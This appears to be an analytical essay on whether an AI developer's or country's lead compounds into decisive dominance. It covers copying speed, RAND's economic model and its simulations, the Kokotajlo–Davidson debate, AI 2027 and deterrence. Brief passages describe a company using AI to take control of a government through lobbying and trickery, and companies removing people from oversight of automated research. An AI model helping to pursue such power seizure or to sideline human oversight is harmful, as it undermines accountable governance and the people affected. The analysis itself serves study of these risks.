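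### How fast copying has to be

If a follower relies entirely on copying and takes three months to copy each advance, a leader whose efficiency triples every year stays 32% ahead. The gap stays at 32% only if the copying delay shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, to six weeks if the leader moves twice as fast and nine days if it moves ten times as fast. At that pace, if the follower still needed three weeks to train a model with the new methods, the leader would be 88% ahead.

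A follower that also does good research of its own needs much less from copying, which then only has to make up the difference between the two developers' rates of progress. With returns to research of 1, the gap stops growing when

ln(ratio) = (k^λ − 1) · g · τ

Here *ratio* is the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's, *g* is the growth rate that the follower's own research produces, and τ (tau) is the average time before the follower learns one of the leader's methods. If the follower's own research would triple the follower's efficiency every year, *g* is about 1.1 per year. The table gives the ratio at which the gap settles when λ is 0.5.

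| Average time to copy a method | 20% compute edge | 20% compute edge, research ten times as fast | 11-fold compute edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| 3 months | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.11 | 2.9 | 13 |

At the current pace of research, a 20% compute edge gives the leader almost no advantage in methods if rivals copy them within three months, so it keeps little more than its extra chips. Even if copying takes a year, the leader's advantage is limited to 11%. The 20% edge matters much more if research becomes ten times as fast while copying stays slow. An 11-fold edge, like the possible US edge over China described in Anthropic's policy paper, produces a large gap unless copying is very quick.

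The formula assumes that the follower's own discoveries add to the ones it copies. If the follower mostly rediscovers what the leader has found, the true gap is closer to the first calculation. In both cases, the gap depends mainly on whether copying speeds up along with research.

### Leaks when AI systems do the research

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Tom Davidson disagreed about whether rivals can copy what the leader finds in a discussion of Davidson's essay on countries. Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI systems made one country progress a hundred times faster, its rivals' engineers would still need about as long as before to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would probably be obsolete.

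Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks once AI systems do the research, because hardly any humans will need to know the important secrets and a foreign government can't place a human spy among researchers that are all software. He thinks a company could stop its AI systems from leaking far more easily than an industry can stop its employees. A country well into an intelligence explosion would also be much harder to hack.

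Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. He thought selling o1 and publishing about it probably did more to spread the idea than spies did. He expected companies to keep selling because AI labour is worth most when combined with workers and factories, most of which are abroad. If one government banned such sales, its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to foreign rivals. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, when the imitator has the same kind of help and starts with clues.

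The two had different rivals in mind. Kokotajlo was imagining rivals without comparable AI, and agreed that copying would speed up almost a hundredfold if both sides had such AI. But a rival six months behind wouldn't have it. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's research runs at a hundred times the normal speed, a project six months behind hasn't yet built AI that matches the best human researchers.

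Davidson replied that six months in such an explosion might correspond to a millionfold difference in effective compute, and conceded that copying could then be too slow. He still thought the follower would get roughly equal AI once the explosion ended. Kokotajlo agreed that others could then nearly catch up if many years of slower industrial growth followed, but he thinks the leader's economy would take off too soon for that.

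Their disagreement therefore depends on how far behind the follower is when research speeds up. With λ at 0.5, a 20% compute edge alone would make the follower take 9.5% longer than the leader, putting it about 17 days behind over a six-month burst, rather than six months. At a hundred times the normal pace, 17 days would contain more than four and a half years of ordinary progress, so the follower's AI researchers would be clearly worse than the leader's. But they would still work far faster than humans, and Kokotajlo expects copying to speed up too in that case. A head start of several months fits his original argument much better.

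Davidson also pointed out that competition between leading projects would help everyone else. If two American developers are about equally advanced and both sell their models to other companies, neither can easily refuse customers who want to use the models for copying. Everyone else would lose that protection if one developer got far enough ahead to stop worrying about the other's sales.

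## When a gap becomes decisive

Whether a lead compounds is a different question from whether it lets the leader win. A lead can widen for years without ever letting the leader shut out its rivals. It can also be decisive while shrinking, if the leader acts before the follower catches up.

By Bostrom's definition, a state or company has a decisive strategic advantage at a given moment if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". It still has the advantage if it never seeks domination.

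*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, defines such an advantage by how the lead changes. Feedback between the leader's AI, its use of that AI and its investment must keep widening its lead in productivity and income, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in the time that matters. A large outside shock could still restore it. Sytsma stresses that this is a capacity to dominate, whatever the leader intends, and that it needn't last forever.

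The test in Sytsma's simulations is weaker than that definition. It counts every run in which the gap tends to grow, however slowly. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average about 30% higher than the follower's, which few people would call decisive.

### A two-month lead

Suppose the leader is two months ahead when AI research speeds up. A 20% compute edge alone would produce that lead after about 21 months of research, since the follower takes 9.5% longer to make the same progress. The table shows how much better the leader's methods are, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples in a year at the ordinary pace.

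| Speed of research | Ordinary progress in two months | Leader's efficiency divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 months | 1.2 |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 1.4 |
| 10 times as fast | 20 months | 6.2 |
| 100 times as fast | almost 17 years | about 90 million |

The last figure is hard to take literally, since developers would have to train many generations of models in those two months. But even a sixfold advantage in efficiency would let the leader run six times as many AI researchers as the other developer with the same compute.

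However wide the gap is, the follower will have the leader's current methods in two months if nothing interrupts its research. For the lead to be decisive, the leader has to do something lasting in that time. It could rent more chips, as Anthropic did when SpaceX handed over its Colossus data centres within about two months. It couldn't build a chip factory and would struggle to build many weapons.

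Software can be deployed faster than new hardware. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability in hacking, targeting or drone swarm control within weeks of getting it. A two-month lead could therefore be decisive if the leader could disable its rival's data centres or weapons with software alone. If the leader needed new hardware, two months would probably be too short.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

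Economic feedback could also turn a short lead into a longer one. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two economies, or blocs of allied economies, in which AI can do any work that people can. It tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (Δx), how widely its economy uses AI (Δz), and its hardware for running AI (Δh). A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, matters when investment adjusts slowly.

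The model measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the two are equal, 0.18 means the leader is 20% ahead, and 4.6 means it is ahead a hundredfold. After the initial head start has faded, and while there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

rate of change of Δx = λx · Δx + β · Δz

rate of change of Δz = ρ · Δx + λz · Δz

rate of change of Δh = μ · Δy + λh · Δh

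Here Δy is the gap in income, which equals Δx + Δz if investment adjusts quickly. These λs and this β are unrelated to those in the research equation, where λ stood for duplicated work and β for improvements getting harder to find.

| Symbol | Meaning in RAND's model | Range simulated |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the gap in AI use affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
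| λh | How the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware investment | 0.003 to 0.10 |

A gap with a negative λ closes by itself, because the follower copies or catches up. At a λ of −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the technology gap grows faster the larger it gets, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Suppose the leader's technology starts 20% ahead and λx is 0.25, with no other feedback. The leader's technology is then 26% ahead after one year, nine times the follower's after ten years, and a hundred times the follower's after about 13.

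Even with a negative λx, the leader can pull away through what Sytsma calls a *deployment flywheel*. Better AI gets used more, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The gaps grow if

βρ > λx · λz

The left side is the strength of this loop, and the right side is the strength of copying and catching up. In Sytsma's example, λx and λz are both −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.9, the left side is 0.81, so the leader pulls away, even though each gap would close if the other didn't keep reopening it.

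When hardware is scarce, an economy can use only as much AI as its hardware can run. The leader can still pull away by spending its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more. With fast investment, this happens if

βμ > λx · (λh + μ)

In the same example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap grows. Sytsma also describes a "scaling wall", where β is 0.05, μ is 0.01 and all three λs are −0.25. The left side is then 0.0005 and the right side is 0.06, so the follower catches up.

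Scarce hardware can therefore act as a barrier. A follower that has copied the leader's AI perfectly still can't use it widely without enough hardware, and it has less income to buy more. In an extreme case, with a hundredfold income gap and a μ of 0.1, the leader would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's entire output over ten years. But this requires the leader to be able to turn money into hardware. While chip factories are running at full capacity, μ may be close to zero, except for what the leader can buy or rent from others.

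### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from their ranges. The leader got a head start lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. In every combination, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, meaning that the gaps tended to close. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs. (To get there from equality in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.)

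A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changed how many runs converged. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, and 62% did after a two-year one. Slow investment delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment produced the gap in 80 of the other runs, and the deployment flywheel in only two, because an economy that uses more and more AI usually runs short of hardware. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer. This growth is far too slow to matter for our two-month lead. Even with λx at its maximum of 0.5 and no other feedback, a 20% technology gap would grow only to about 22% in two months.

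Sytsma drew each parameter uniformly from its range, whether or not the values in it were equally plausible, so these percentages do not show how likely each outcome is. About 62.5% of the draws had a positive λx because 62.5% of its range is above zero. Given the other ranges, the gaps grow in every one of those runs. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the range chosen for λx.

About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative λx. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

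### Where the range for λx comes from

The upper end of the range for λx fits our two developers badly. Sytsma starts with an estimate from Eth and Davidson that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automation makes this four times as fast, but only for the leader. Half of the progress counts towards the quality of AI, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. This gives

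0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

In a near-tie, the follower automates its own research weeks or months later and gets the same speed-up. The leader then no longer has the speed advantage that the formula measures. Its lead can still grow for other reasons, such as more compute or returns to research above 1.

The formula also yields the wrong kind of number. It gives the amount automation adds to the gap each year, regardless of the gap's size, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

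The lower end of the range, −0.30, may understate how fast followers copy. At that value, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based it on how fast companies' research loses its value across the economy, but AI developers have copied each other much faster than that. Suppose both developers have automated their research and have equal compute, r is 1.2, duplicated work is treated as in the earlier calculations, and efficiency rises tenfold a year. Under the research equation, the gap then widens itself at a rate of about 0.19 a year. If the follower copies each method after a year on average, copying closes the gap at a rate of 1 a year. The equivalent of λx is about −0.8, far below anything Sytsma simulated. The gap would grow by itself only if research became about five times as fast as this and copying did not speed up.

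Sytsma presents the results as a study of mechanisms and warns against reading them as forecasts. The model leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI, and it assumes that copying gets no stronger as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if copying did get stronger, fewer runs would diverge, and some that now diverge without limit would settle at a very large gap. The model is most useful for showing that a lead can lock in without an intelligence explosion, though its runs suggest this rarely leads to extreme gaps within 20 years.

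### How much the follower can still do

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its hardware growth, for example through controls on chips and supplies. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

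| Policy | Strength | Prevented with positive λx | Prevented with negative λx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

*Decisive Economic Advantage* concludes that policies work poorly once an intelligence explosion is under way, but this result depends on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can stop the technology gap from compounding only if λx started below 0.06, which covers about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work better.

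Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the slower routes less well, because strong denial there worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and was three times as effective as weak denial that began at the same fivefold gap.

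### Kokotajlo's case for gradual progress

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is gradual and spread across many projects. Many people who doubt that anyone will gain such an advantage expect this kind of progress. Kokotajlo started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

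Several times in the past 300 years, Kokotajlo argued, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years should be worth as much as 30 years were then. (Our two-month lead is a little over half the shorter figure.)

To explain how a project might get that far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each publish some ideas and keep others secret. Every project can use the published ideas as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets makes the fastest progress, even if the others together discover far more. Kokotajlo expected leaks to lag behind research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies in the American project. He thought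 there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it in its original form. He had confused a lead in ideas, which grows if every project keeps its ideas secret, with a lead in time, which doesn't. If the leader discovers only a tenth of the new ideas it uses and everyone has access to the rest, its lead in time shrinks sharply as general progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

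The correction matters less for a company that makes most of its discoveries itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a gradual acceleration would probably have enough to become dominant. He also still believed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. If so, a lead measured in months could become more dangerous even as it shrinks.

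### The leader in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, a much larger head start than any real developer seems to have. OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind. At the end of 2025, its data centres, described as the biggest ever built, are equivalent to 2.5 million H100 chips, about 44% more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and the company is moving faster than its competitors.

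Several competitors release models that match or beat OpenBrain's previous public one, including one that anyone can download. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model that it has already been using for research. China has 12% of the world's AI compute and is about six months behind. The Chinese government then starts to bring the country's developers together, and almost half of China's compute goes to a single collective. Stealing OpenBrain's model would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%.

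*AI 2027* assumes the head start of several months. It therefore helps readers think through what such a lead would mean, but it is little evidence that a developer with 20% more compute would get one.

### A rival slightly behind can still deter

Even a large technical lead may not be enough to dominate a state that can fight back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states overestimate what they would gain by being the first to build AI that matches the best people at everything. Advocates of a race seem to assume that at some point, being one step ahead in capability is enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that a state would need a much larger lead, with its AI at level 30, say, and its rival's at level 15.

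Weapons take time to build, so a lead in AI may not quickly bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose study of earlier technologies suggests that better AI is unlikely to bring it quickly. On this view, military strength still depends mostly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics is slow. A rival with nuclear weapons is even harder to dominate, and the leader might need new kinds of weapons or far better strategic decisions to overcome that rival.

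The rival can also act before the lead gets that large. It could steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth protects against the best-equipped states. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres or hit them with missiles. These options make a lead harder to turn into dominance but also more dangerous, because a state that expects to lose its ability to resist has a reason to attack first.

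Better AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves describe how AI could locate missiles and submarines, or let autonomous weapons disable the systems that command them. They also allow that successive software improvements could produce a large lead if the returns didn't diminish quickly, and they call it an open question whether anyone will get far enough ahead.

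In our test case, a nuclear-armed rival two months behind could probably still deter the leader at the ordinary pace of research, or at ten times that pace. At a hundred times that pace, nobody can predict with much confidence what the leader's software could do. But the rival's missiles would still work unless the leader had found a way to disable them, and the leader would need to be very sure that it had.

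### When the follower gives up

A leader can also win because its rival stops trying. The economist Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 1983 that even a tiny lead can have this effect in a race for a patent. Suppose two firms compete for a single prize, research progresses predictably, and each firm can see how far the other has got. A follower that can never get ahead would spend money on research and win nothing, so it drops out at once. The leader can then slow down.

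The follower stays in the race if it has a good enough chance of *leapfrogging* the leader. Leapfrogging is possible when discoveries depend partly on luck, or when the follower can make progress for a while without the leader noticing. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and staying in the race costs the follower $30 million. If the follower has no chance of overtaking, staying in loses it $30 million, but with a 40% chance it gains $10 million on average, so it stays in.

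AI development today looks much more like the race with leapfrogging. Developers hide their best models for months, the company with the best public model has changed often, and good ideas are hard to predict. There are also many prizes instead of one, since a company can earn billions of dollars with the second-best model.

Automation could make the race more predictable, however. If progress came to depend mostly on how much compute a company had, and everyone could estimate that, a follower with fewer chips would have less hope of overtaking. A company that needs outside money could then lose its funding because investors believed that leads compound, even if that belief was wrong. Google and Meta run less of that risk because their other businesses bring in money.

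### Claims about countries and claims about companies

AI companies' best-known statements about lasting leads concern leads between countries. In a January 2025 essay on American controls on chip exports to China, Amodei raised the possibility that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, because AI systems would eventually help make smarter ones.

By May 2026 Anthropic was more confident. Its paper on competition with China argues that America's advantage in compute compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, objects that Anthropic's policy papers resemble religious dogma and show that the company is unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

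In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply the same phrase to a race among AI developers in which an early lead could become permanent. They write that "these companies themselves expect" this, but their only source is Anthropic's paper, which is about the United States and China. The mechanism could work for companies too, but their compute leads over each other are far smaller than the elevenfold American lead considered in Anthropic's paper.

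Pistillo and colleagues use the prospect of a permanent lead to explain why companies may hand over more and more research decisions to AI. People slow down an otherwise automated process, and Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for someone to respond. A company that thinks a few weeks could decide the race has a strong reason to take people out of the process, even if that belief is wrong.

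Anthropic's own paper doesn't treat a lead in models as final, either. It says competition with China has no finish line, and that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. Even in its favourable scenario, where America is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030.

### Why dominance is harder for a company

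In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. A company needs chips, power and other supplies from the rest of the economy, and has to offer something in return. Christiano expected projects that traded their innovations to move much faster than those that kept them to themselves. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war, because it might use AI to take control of the government through lobbying, activism and trickery.

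In Davidson's argument about economic growth, a leading country starts much closer to half of world output, the threshold in Forethought's essay on countries, than a leading company does. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would have to double its share to pass the threshold. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. Anthropic earned about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, while the world produces roughly $100 trillion a year. At that rate, its annual revenue would have to grow more than 1,500-fold to equal half of today's world output. Davidson nevertheless calls it "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world.

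Since most workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson expects American AI systems to direct production in places like Germany. The new robots and factories would then be abroad too, where the leader would struggle to stop others from copying them. A leading AI company would have even less control over this production than its government.

Davidson suggests that a dominant country could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But this would only preserve a dominance the country already had, unless a small advantage on Earth were enough to let it take most of those resources.

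RAND's hardware feedback is probably weaker between companies as well. A country that falls behind has less income to invest, but a company that falls behind can raise money from investors, rent chips from the same suppliers as the leader and hire the leader's staff. A company that gets far ahead still operates under a government, which can regulate it, split it up or take over its data centres. A two-month lead over other companies would give it little protection against this unless it had already gained influence over that government.
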